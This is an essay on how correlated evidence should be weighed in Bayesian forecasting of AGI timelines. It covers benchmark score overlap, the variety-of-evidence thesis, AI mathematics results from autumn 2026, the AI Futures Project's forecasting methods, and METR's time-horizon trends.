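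Standard accounts of probability contain an easily missed warning about this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, the outcomes of separate experiments are usually independent given a specific hypothesis *together with its auxiliaries*, which are background claims such as how a measuring device responds to what it measures. "Benchmarks track real progress" is an auxiliary claim, and the scores in the example are independent only once we fix whether it is true. Good made a related point, which he credited to the statistician Herman Rubin. For results to be independent both when a hypothesis is true and when it is false, the hypothesis and its negation usually both have to be "simple", meaning that each fixes a definite probability for every outcome. "AGI is probably decades away" is far from simple in this sense, because it covers many possible worlds that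 differ in what benchmarks measure, and any of these differences can make results correlated.

### When more agreement means less evidence

In the benchmark example, more good scores eventually stop helping, but with a slightly different kind of doubt they lower confidence. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows this with a hypothetical Roman pot, found in Britain and equally likely to have been made there or in Italy. British clay contains a trace element, and a laboratory test for it gives the wrong answer 30% of the time. But 1% of pots came from makers in either country who added the element themselves, and these pots test positive 90% of the time. Confidence that the pot is British rises to 95% after five positive tests. It then declines toward 50% as the positives continue, because a long unbroken run of them is much more likely with one of the unusual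 pots than with an ordinary British one.

Gunn and colleagues also applied the idea to police line-ups, using error rates from experiments on eyewitnesses. They assumed that a biased line-up leads 90% of witnesses to pick the suspect, guilty or not. If 1% of line-ups are biased, and the suspect starts with a 50% chance of being guilty, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% with three unanimous witnesses, so no number of them can establish guilt with 95% confidence. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues found a precedent in ancient Jewish law, under which a court that voted unanimously to convict someone of a capital crime had to acquit.

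Leaked test questions could do the same to benchmark scores. Suppose that under either model there is a 5% chance that a developer's training data contained the questions from all the benchmarks it reports. If the questions leaked, each score has a 99% chance of being good. If they didn't, the chance is 80% under the short model and 50% under the long. For an unbroken run of good scores, the likelihood ratio in favor of the short model peaks at 4.8 after six scores, then falls to 3.2 after ten and 1.3 after twenty.

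If 16 of the 20 scores are good and four are bad, the likelihood ratio is 47. The four failures make a leak extremely improbable, so the 16 successes count at nearly full value. A mixed record can therefore be far stronger evidence for the short model than a perfect one. This result assumes a leak that affects every benchmark and almost guarantees success, and real leaks are usually patchier. But it is a good reason to look at where a system fails before weighing its successes.

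### Why people who see the same evidence may never agree

*Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) showed that a well-known argument in economics depends heavily on everyone knowing what the evidence means. The argument says that reasonable people who see the same evidence for long enough should end up with the same beliefs, wherever they started. In the paper's model, two people watch an endless series of signals to work out which of several states the world is in. Each is uncertain how often each signal appears in each state, and neither rules out any frequency.

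After enough signals, both people know the long-run frequency of each signal and can learn nothing more from the series. Each person's final belief is the same as if she had updated once, on those frequencies, according to how probable she had thought them in each state. So infinitely many signals yield a finite likelihood ratio, just as an unlimited run of good scores yields a ratio of 2. The ratio depends on each person's opinions about what signals mean, and people with different opinions generally reach different final beliefs.

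A small change to the benchmark example shows how this applies to AI. Two forecasters both start with 25% on the short model. The first thinks that if the long model is true, there is a 50% chance that benchmarks don't track real progress, while the second puts that chance at 5%. Good scores then arrive 80% of the time, for years. The first forecaster ends at 40% on the short model and the second at 87%. Both used the same evidence correctly, but they now differ by 47 points. They also now agree about every future benchmark, since both expect 80% of the scores to be good. Acemoglu and colleagues emphasize that agreeing about future signals is different from agreeing about what the signals are supposed to reveal. This may be part of why people with very different timelines can make such similar predictions about next year's benchmarks.

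The paper illustrates the logic with a university president who must decide on a promotion in a field she doesn't know. The head of the department tells her that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. Three papers by the candidate in that journal would impress her, and five would impress her more. If the candidate had 2,000, she would conclude that the head was wrong about the journal.

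The paper's main result is that a little uncertainty about signals can produce a large disagreement. Suppose one person is almost sure that an informative signal will appear 70% of the time in the true state, and another is almost sure that it will appear 71% of the time. Each also allows a tiny chance that the signals are meaningless. If the frequency turns out to be 70%, the first person learns the truth. The second thought 70% nearly impossible unless the signals were meaningless, so she concludes that they are and returns to her original belief. If their original probabilities were one third and two thirds, they end up at least a third apart, and both could have predicted that they would.

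This stronger result probably matters less for AI forecasting. It takes an enormous number of signals to tell 70% from 71% reliably, and the paper also proves that when uncertainty about the signals is small, the two people's beliefs stay close together for a long time before they separate. The result also depends on the exact probability distribution that describes each person's uncertainty. If extreme surprises are as improbable as under a normal distribution, small uncertainty leads to small disagreement.

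It does matter whether people are sure that the signals point in the right direction. An earlier version of the paper, *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2006), proved that two people will agree in the end if both are certain that each signal appears more than half the time in the state it is meant to indicate, even if they don't know how much more. Forecasters who doubt that benchmarks track progress lack that certainty, because on one version of their long model, good scores are the usual outcome even though AGI is far away. In an example from the 2006 paper, an economist who believes that subsidies don't affect investment tends to doubt a study that finds they do. This is sometimes stubbornness, but it can also be a correct application of Bayes' rule by someone who was unsure about the method from the start.

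### Results that are worth more together

Multiplying the likelihood ratios of correlated results can also understate the evidence. In the formula for the effective number, *r* can be negative, meaning that whatever pushes one score up tends to push the other down. Two scores with a correlation of −0.5 count as four independent ones, because their errors largely cancel.

Suppose a developer can concentrate its training on either coding or mathematics, at the expense of the other. On the long model, a system has a 50% chance of a good score in each, but a good coding score lowers the chance of a good mathematics score to 10%. On the short model, the chance is 60% for each, and a good coding score lowers the chance of a good mathematics score to 50%. Each good score taken alone has a likelihood ratio of 1.2 in favor of the short model, and multiplying the two gives 1.44. The chain rule instead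 multiplies the ratio for coding by the ratio for mathematics given good coding, which is 50% / 10% = 5, so the correct ratio is 1.2 × 5 = 6. The simple product is too low because it ignores how much harder it is to do well at both on the long model.

A finding that has no evidential value on its own can also become strong evidence when combined with other results. Suppose the forecaster who has seen ten good scores, and is stuck just below a ratio of 2, now reads a careful study showing that benchmarks do track real progress. Before seeing any scores, she gave this a 50% chance on both models, so the study alone would have a ratio of 1. After ten good scores, the finding still has a probability of 50% on the short model but only 0.9% on the long one, because the scores have almost eliminated the version of the long model on which benchmarks track progress. The study's ratio is now 55, and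 the total is 110. Once a forecaster is near her ceiling, evidence about what benchmarks measure is far more useful to her than another benchmark score.

Multiplying the likelihood ratios overstates the evidence for the short model if the first result raises the probability of the second by a larger factor on the long model than on the short one. It understates the evidence if the factor is larger on the short model. Even positively correlated results can therefore be stronger evidence together than the product of their ratios indicates, and this possibility started a long dispute among philosophers of science.

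### Does varied evidence confirm more?

The dispute is over the variety-of-evidence thesis, that varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than uniform evidence, other things being equal. Bovens and Hartmann found exceptions to it in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, though most scientists would find the thesis obvious. In their model, an instrument is either perfectly reliable or a randomizer that gives a positive report with some fixed probability whatever the facts are. They ask whether two positive reports support a hypothesis more strongly when they come from one instrument or from two.

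Suppose each instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, meaning always right, and an unreliable instrument gives a positive report at random 20% of the time. One positive report then has a likelihood ratio of 2.25 in favor of the claim it tests. Reports from two separate instruments are independent given whether the claim is true, so two positive reports have a ratio of 2.25², or 5.06. Two positive reports from the *same* instrument have a ratio of 7.25, because an unreliable instrument is unlikely to give two in a row, so the repetition is evidence that the instrument is reliable. If both probabilities are 50%, two separate instruments are better, with a ratio of 9 compared with 5 for one instrument. In general, two instruments are better only if the probability that an instrument is unreliable, multiplied by the probability that an unreliable instrument gives a negative report, is below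 one half.

Claveau (2013) objected to treating unreliable instruments as randomizers, arguing that they are more often biased and err in the same direction every time. A scale that reads two kilos too heavy today will do so again tomorrow. If an unreliable instrument in the example always gives a positive report or always gives a negative one, a second report from it adds no evidence. The ratio for two reports from one instrument therefore stays at 2.25, while one report from each of two instruments still gives 5.06. In this model, two fully independent sources always give stronger support than a single source. But Claveau also found that when sources are partly independent, making them a little more independent can sometimes weaken their support.

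Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, traced that last finding to Claveau's measure of partial independence, which he showed to be inconsistent in two respects. With a simpler measure, the new exceptions disappear. The original exceptions remain, so Landes didn't consider the thesis vindicated. *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, by Osimani and Landes, describes a model with further exceptions, in which good instruments sometimes make mistakes and biased ones favor positive results but don't always give them.

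Evidence can also vary in which prediction of a hypothesis it tests. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier kept Claveau's biased instruments and compared two sources reporting on the same prediction with two sources reporting on different predictions. Sources with independent reliability were always better than sources with shared reliability, but testing two predictions was not always better than testing one twice. In Claveau's own model, the thesis failed only when sources were at least 82% likely to be unreliable, so he had hoped to save it by restricting it to reasonably trustworthy sources. That restriction is not enough, because some of the new exceptions involve sources that are probably reliable.

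A second result can lower the combined likelihood ratio even if that result alone would favor the same model as the first. Suppose an anonymous tipster claims to know what an AI company has built, and there is a 60% chance that she really knows. If she doesn't, there is a 90% chance that she says yes to everything and a 10% chance that she says no to everything. A forecaster asks her about two surprising abilities, each of which has a 30% chance of existing on the short model and 10% on the long. Her first yes has a ratio of 1.29 in favor of the short model. After she says yes to the second ability too, the combined ratio falls to 1.13. A tipster who knew the truth would probably have said no at least once, so two yeses suggest that she says yes to everything. If she had merely repeated her first claim, the ratio would have stayed at 1.29. Bovens and Hartmann found the same effect with randomizing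 instruments.

Claveau and Grenier concluded that the thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb". Landes and Destercke (2025), in *On the value of varied evidence for imprecise probabilities*, later found that it also fails for people who hold ranges of probability instead of single numbers.

It is a decent rule of thumb for AI results, because Claveau's picture of unreliability fits them better than the randomizer does. A benchmark with leaked questions, or one whose scores don't carry over to real work, errs in the same direction each time a new system takes it. Repeating the test does little to show that it is sound, but a different kind of test might. The exceptions matter most for sources a forecaster has little reason to trust, such as rumors about unreleased systems. Ten different and equally astonishing claims from one such source may be worth less than the first one alone.

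## How much do AI results overlap in practice?

Google released Gemini 3 with a table showing the model ahead of its rivals on 19 benchmarks. A forecaster can't multiply 19 likelihood ratios as if the results were independent, but treating the table as a single result might be wrong too, because no system is equally good at everything. Several groups have measured how closely benchmark scores move together, although their measurements aren't quite what the forecaster needs.

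### One factor behind most scores

The usual way to measure overlap is principal component analysis. The analyst makes a table with a row for each AI system and a column for each benchmark, then finds the weighted sum of the columns that captures the most variation between systems. With ten unrelated benchmarks, the best weighted sum would capture little more than a tenth of the variation. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) reports that the best sum captured nearly 80% for 77 systems on eight benchmarks, which ranged from common sense to programming. Adding the next two components brought the total to about 97%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used a related method and reports that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance across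 156 systems and ten benchmarks.

The share was lower, about half, in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which covered a more varied set of benchmarks created since 2023, including video comprehension and a factory-building game. Most systems had no scores on many of the benchmarks, so Epoch AI estimated the missing scores from those of similar systems, which probably makes the benchmarks look more alike than they are. Only one other component stood out from noise, and only barely. It had high weights on tasks that the AI carries out over many steps, and negative weights on vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness" because the five systems that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

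Epoch AI also publishes a single score for each system, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it. Each system gets one number for its capability, and each benchmark gets one for its difficulty and one for its slope. The predicted score follows an S-shaped curve σ that runs from 0% to 100%:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

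Ho and colleagues fitted a model in which a system whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. They used 1,324 scores from 179 systems on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the model's predictions accounted for 81% of the variance on average. They also pointed out a flaw in the method that counting headlines shares. If someone split a benchmark into two similar halves, the method would give it double the weight, although the split adds no information.

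Epoch AI suggested two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds and would largely repeat one another. But rising scores imply progress on jobs that no benchmark covers in the deep world, and only on abilities that developers have worked on in the contingent one. Epoch AI took Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding and its systems had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. If that gap closed, either explanation could still hold, because Anthropic may have worked on mathematics separately.

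### Correlation across systems is not correlation within a hypothesis

These studies show that systems that score high on one benchmark tend to score high on others. The forecaster needs the correlation that remains when she assumes that one of her two models is true.

The two correlations can differ widely. Among systems released between 2019 and 2025, general ability might vary three times as much (in standard deviations) as the benchmark-specific part of each score. Any two benchmarks then have a correlation of 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9, and by the formula for the effective number of observations, 20 benchmarks count as 1.1 independent ones. But most of that variation is the difference between old systems and new ones, which the forecaster already knows about. If her uncertainty about the general ability of next year's best system is only half as large as the benchmark-specific part, the correlation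 relevant to her forecast is 0.25/(0.25 + 1) = 0.2, and the same 20 benchmarks count as 4.2 independent ones.

Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, but warned that including a wide range of models can raise the correlation. Its data on one measure run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test will rank systems that far apart in the same order. Benchmarks that cover only a year or so of releases are more likely to rank systems differently.

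An Oxford master's thesis, Kearns (2026), *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, comes closest to measuring the correlation between AI results with a common driver held fixed. Kearns found an average rank correlation of 0.64 between 19 subtasks of a reasoning benchmark. After he subtracted the part of each score that the system's size predicted, the average fell to 0.48. If the formula applies roughly to rank correlations, the effective number of subtasks rises only from 1.5 to 2.0. However, size is a poor substitute for a hypothesis about AGI. It explained between 12% and 52% of the variation in each subtask's scores, so other drivers such as release date and training methods probably account for some of the remaining correlation. Nobody seems to have measured the correlation between surprises, meaning the differences between actual and expected scores. That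 would require forecasters to write down the scores they expect on many benchmarks in advance.

### Where the overlap comes from

AI results overlap partly because a few systems produce most of them, as with Gemini 3's 19 records. Different companies' systems also improve together because the companies adopt the same methods. Ho and colleagues fitted a line with one bend to the capability of the best systems over time. The bend came in April 2024, after which the pace of improvement nearly doubled. Every system that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The date of the bend is rough, since the method found accelerations in 38% of simulations that contained none. But a forecaster who counted the 2025 records in mathematics, science and coding as separate surprises was largely counting the spread of one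 technique.

Faults in a test can also affect every company's scores at once. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, was for a time the standard measure of AI coding. OpenAI, which created the test, gave up on it in February 2026 and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Engineers had reviewed 138 problems that an OpenAI system often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also probed one of its own systems and one each from Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions, so they had seen this material in training.

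The best score on this benchmark had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, a gain of 30 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning drew on the release notes of the software being fixed. Leaked answers may not explain the whole gain, because earlier systems may have solved some of the same 31. But the leak came from public code that most developers train on, so strong scores from three companies were much weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would have been.

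The overlap that matters most for timelines is probably a bias toward tasks whose answers are easy to check. The testing organization METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is the length, in human working time, of tasks it completes 50% of the time. In early 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research estimated in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that time horizons were about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas than on METR's own tasks. He had expected them to be about four times longer. He thought they were two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies than on METR's. If both estimates are right, the same system's time horizon is 40 to 60 times longer on the first kind of task than on the second.

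Greenblatt's explanation is that checkability helps in two ways. Developers can train a system on tasks that a computer can grade, and the system can then test its own work, find its mistakes and keep going. In his trials, AI completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on two very large software projects. On a hard AI research task, it made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, largely because it was bad at finding ideas and choosing between them. He judged that AI's taste in ideas was improving substantially more slowly than its general ability to carry out tasks. These are one researcher's estimates from a handful of projects, and he called them tentative, but he had predicted a smaller gap and changed his mind because of the evidence.

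Benchmarks need answers that someone can grade, preferably a computer, so most published AI results come from tasks that are easy to check, where AI is strongest. If the long model is true because judgement improves slowly, a stream of successes on these tasks is still almost as likely as it is under the short model. Further successes therefore soon stop favoring either model.

### A tally of autumn 2026

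Autumn 2026 is a good test of these ideas because many of its AI results were astonishing. On October 6, OpenAI released a large batch of AI-written mathematics that included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is intractable (Aaronson 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how often prime numbers occur. Three days later, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the famous P ≠ NP problem. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day, according to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson 2026).

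In November, AI systems also achieved three notable scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. The best systems had scored under 1% in March. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. His *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's systems. The economic news was less striking. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) put growth in output per hour over the previous year at the low end of its range for the past two years.

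That makes eight items, but people count results differently. Aaronson put the number of results in OpenAI's October batch at 372, while Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, put it at 706. If each result had a likelihood ratio of 1.05 and the forecaster multiplied them, she would get 26 bits of evidence from Aaronson's count and 50 from Williams's. The strength of the evidence can't depend on how someone divides up a press release, so she has to group the results by cause.

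The four proof announcements clearly belong in one group. The ARC-AGI-3 scores overlap with them because both come from the same two companies and can be graded by a computer. Two of the three scores come from a single system, and their 30-point difference comes from the setup. Productivity has different causes, since it depends on what millions of firms do with AI and on much that has nothing to do with AI.

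One reason to treat the proofs as a single observation is that two companies produced all of them within seven weeks. The Unique Games and Riemann proofs and both VP ≠ VNP proofs have versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of an argument. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) described how Lean had also been central to two rival efforts in September on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The people overlap as well. Alpöge worked on one of those efforts and had helped check an earlier result on the Riemann zeta function, which Anthropic described as an unintended byproduct of asking Claude about the Riemann hypothesis.

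By November, too, one proof had made the next less surprising. Aaronson (2026), *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalls that the evening before the Riemann announcement, someone asked him whether an AI proof was still several years away. He answered that nobody should be sure of such things anymore. The chain rule uses the Riemann proof's ratio *given* the October batch, and for someone with Aaronson's expectations that ratio was already closer to 1.

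There is also a reasonable case that the results overlap little. The problems come from different fields, and success on one doesn't supply the ideas for another. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said that the AI proof contains a completely new construction. The two VP ≠ VNP proofs also differ, since Anthropic's establishes a stronger bound than OpenAI's. Many informed people still expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unsolved. Williams reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem, one of a short list that includes Riemann and Navier–Stokes, would be solved by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of Riemann might come in 2050. If people had been able to tell from the earlier proofs what to expect, these forecasts would have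 been much more optimistic.

But surprising proofs favor the short model only if the long model made them even less likely, and some of the surprise may have been about how close the problems were to being solved. Three computer scientists rushed out their own milestone on Unique Games when they heard rumors of an AI proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026). Mathematicians are still checking a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If it holds up, that problem was also closer to being solved than almost anyone thought. The luck of picking a problem that is nearly solved differs from problem to problem, so it makes the proofs less correlated, but it also makes each one weaker evidence about AI.

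The table illustrates the two cases with invented numbers. Each AI result has a ratio of 1.5 in favor of the short model when counted alone. The last two columns show each result's ratio once the results above it are known.

| Result | Counted alone | If the proofs are nearly one observation | If they are several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique Games | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Riemann hypothesis | 1.5 | 1.05 | 1.4 |
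| VP ≠ VNP, Anthropic | 1.5 | 1.02 | 1.2 |
| VP ≠ VNP, OpenAI | 1.5 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| ARC-AGI-3, three scores | 3.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| US productivity growth | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| All together | 14 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Probability of the short model, from 25% | 82% | 33% | 48% |
| Probability of AGI by 2030, from 20% | 54% | 25% | 34% |

On these numbers, the four proof announcements count as 1.2 independent results in one case and 2.4 in the other. All seven AI results count as 1.4 and 3.0. Productivity growth is nearly independent of these results and is only weak evidence against the short model, because firms take time to reorganize around a new technology. Even if the short model is right, productivity could grow slowly in a year shortly before AGI.

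Which case is better depends on the question. For someone forecasting AI's progress in mathematics, the proofs are several observations, because they show the ability in more than one field and at more than one company. For the 2030 question, they are closer to one observation. The main doubt there is whether the ability carries over to work that computers can't check, and none of the four proofs reduces that doubt. Williams raises the possibility that AI could solve the toughest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding, and a fifth proof would do little to rule that out.

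ARC-AGI-3 might add slightly more evidence, because it requires no advanced mathematics. Haznitrama and colleagues found that scores on a visual pattern test correlated at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, the previous version, but at only 0.09 with the average of standard benchmarks. That suggests the ARC tests may measure something the general factor doesn't capture. But the 0.87 figure comes from only six systems, so the true correlation could easily be anywhere from about 0.2 to nearly 1. ARC-AGI-3 also differs considerably from ARC-AGI-2.

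### Three methods that agree

Overlap affects forecasts as well as results. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, used three methods to predict when an "Automated Coder" would arrive. This milestone on the way to AGI is an AI good enough that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, was struck that the methods "independently" gave basically the same answer, and took this as some reason to be more confident.

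One method extrapolates METR's time horizon to the level at which an Automated Coder seems likely. Another extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The third, the group's favorite, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median guesses were that uplift is 2 today, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. In the simplest version of the method, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

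The methods use different data, but they all rely on the same model of how fast "effective compute" (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms) will grow. Each method estimates only how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, and the shared model converts that estimate into a date. If the model overestimates the growth, all three dates will be too early.

They also share a scale of capability. The revenue method assumes that revenue grows exponentially with the ECI, and the group's model treats the ECI as a simple function of effective compute. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ because modeling assumptions set the size of its intervals, so a ten-point step need not mean the same thing at different levels. The time horizon also adds less new information than it might seem to. Ho and colleagues found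 that their capability score predicted 85% of the variance in the logarithm of systems' time horizons.

Finally, the same person, Kokotajlo, chose the inputs to all three methods, and the evidence on uplift allowed very different choices. He regarded 1.04 as roughly a lower bound for today's uplift, while a survey of Anthropic's staff gave 4. With his other guesses unchanged, starting from 1.04 puts the Automated Coder 44 months away. Starting from 4, with the doubling time of about 3.5 months that the surveys suggested, puts it 9 months away. Anyone choosing within that range could, without noticing, pick inputs that give the date he already believed. Kokotajlo also deferred in part to Greenblatt and to his co-author Eli Lifland on the doubling time, so their forecasts are not fully independent confirmation of his.

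The forecasters wrote that they might have been subconsciously biased toward confirming their existing views, though they had tried not to look at results while choosing inputs. Lifland had looked at results from the simplified uplift method before setting his inputs. Kokotajlo said he had guessed his without working out what they implied. That helps guard against bias, but a forecaster's strong sense of how close the Automated Coder is can still influence each guess, even without any arithmetic.

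Close agreement between the three dates is evidence against large, unrelated errors, but it doesn't distinguish accurate methods from methods that are wrong in the same way. If each method had an independent error of about two years, the chance that all three dates would fall within six months of one another would be only about 2%. The chance rises to about 16% if the methods are accurate, with independent errors of only about 0.63 years. But it is also about 16% if each method is typically off by two years and 90% of the variance in their errors is shared, because a shared error moves all three dates together and leaves the gaps between them unchanged.

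If the errors of three methods have a correlation of 0.9, the methods provide as much information as 1.07 independent ones, and averaging them reduces a typical error of two years only to 1.93. Averaging three independent methods would reduce it to 1.15. The real correlation is unknown but probably below 0.9, because the levels of revenue, uplift and time horizon that correspond to an Automated Coder are separate guesses that could have implied conflicting dates. Kokotajlo's adjustment was small in any case, and his final forecast was only slightly more confident than the model's. A stronger test would assign each method to a different forecaster, who would choose its inputs and growth curve before seeing anyone else's date.

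## When does a trend say more than its separate points?

Two results can each have a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 and still settle a question together. Suppose someone repeatedly tosses a penny and a dime together, and either the coins land independently or a hidden magnet makes them match every time. Each coin lands heads half the time in either case, so a person who sees only one of the coins learns nothing about the magnet, however long she watches. But a match has a probability of 1 with the magnet and one half without it, so for a person who sees both coins, each match is one bit of evidence for the magnet. Ten matches in a row give a likelihood ratio of 1,024, and a single mismatch rules the magnet out.

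Under the chain rule, heads on the penny has a ratio of 1. Heads on the dime would also have a ratio of 1 on its own, but after the penny lands heads, heads on the dime has a ratio of 2.

Growth works similarly. Suppose one forecaster thinks an AI ability doubles every four months, another thinks it doubles every seven, and neither has any idea what level a new test will show. Seen alone, the first score is equally probable on both views, and so is a score from a year later. Together, the two scores show how fast the ability grew, which is what the forecasters disagree about.

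### How METR measures a time horizon

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes the upward trend in METR's time horizon as the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding.

To find the length of task that a system completes half the time, METR assembled software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that a computer can grade. It paid skilled professionals to do them, and it uses the geometric mean of their successful times as a task's length. An AI system then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

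log-odds of success = *a* − *b* × log₂(task length)

The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures how difficult a task an AI can do, not how long it can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

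Six attempts at the same task provide much less information than attempts at six separate tasks, because the results of repeated attempts are correlated. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) calculates that if attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts would be all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%.

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (March 2025). METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) summarizes the finding that the horizon had doubled about every seven months across systems released since 2019, possibly speeding up to every four months in 2024. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), also from METR, enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 systems. The doubling times compare as follows.

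| Systems released | Original tasks | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 onward | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onward | 109 days | 89 days |

(The first row of version 1.1 reuses the original estimates for the oldest systems.)

Adding the new tasks cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, though the AI systems hadn't changed. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties.

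The original chart ends in May 2026 with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, when METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's next update, published in November. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities still follow an exponential path, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

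### Telling seven months from four

How long would it take to find out whether the horizon doubles every seven months or every four? Suppose a forecaster knows today's horizon exactly, and each later reading has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.7 doublings, a factor of about 1.6. An error of this size is realistic, since METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 in version 1.1 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, an error of about 0.5 doublings, and its interval for the next system, Opus 4.6, corresponds to 0.9.

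After 12 months, the horizon will have doubled 3 times on the fast hypothesis and 1.71 times on the slow one, a gap of 1.29 doublings. The average evidence in a reading, in nats, is

gap² / (2 × error²) = 1.29² / (2 × 0.7²) = 1.7

| Months from the start | Doublings, slow / fast | Gap | Evidence in one reading | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.57 / 1 | 0.43 | 0.2 nats | 1.2 |
| 12 | 1.71 / 3 | 1.29 | 1.7 nats | 5.4 |
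| 24 | 3.43 / 6 | 2.57 | 6.7 nats | 850 |

(The ratios assume that the reading comes out exactly where the true hypothesis predicts.)

The gap grows in proportion to time, and the evidence grows with the square of the gap. Waiting six times as long therefore gives 36 times the evidence, whereas six times as many independent results of fixed strength give only six times as much. Six readings taken four months apart would provide 17 nats in total if their errors were independent, with less than one nat coming from the first two. Someone who follows every release for eight months may therefore reason well and still learn almost nothing about the growth rate, but may be justifiably sure of it after two years.

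In practice the starting level is also a measurement. If it has the same error as the later reading, the evidence halves, to about 0.8 nats after one year and 3.4 after two. Without the first reading, the forecaster could learn nothing about growth from the second, as with the penny and the dime.

### Cotra's forecast

On January 14, 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted what the longest measured time horizon would be at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest at the time, about five hours. On March 5, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts for software engineering "already feel much too conservative".

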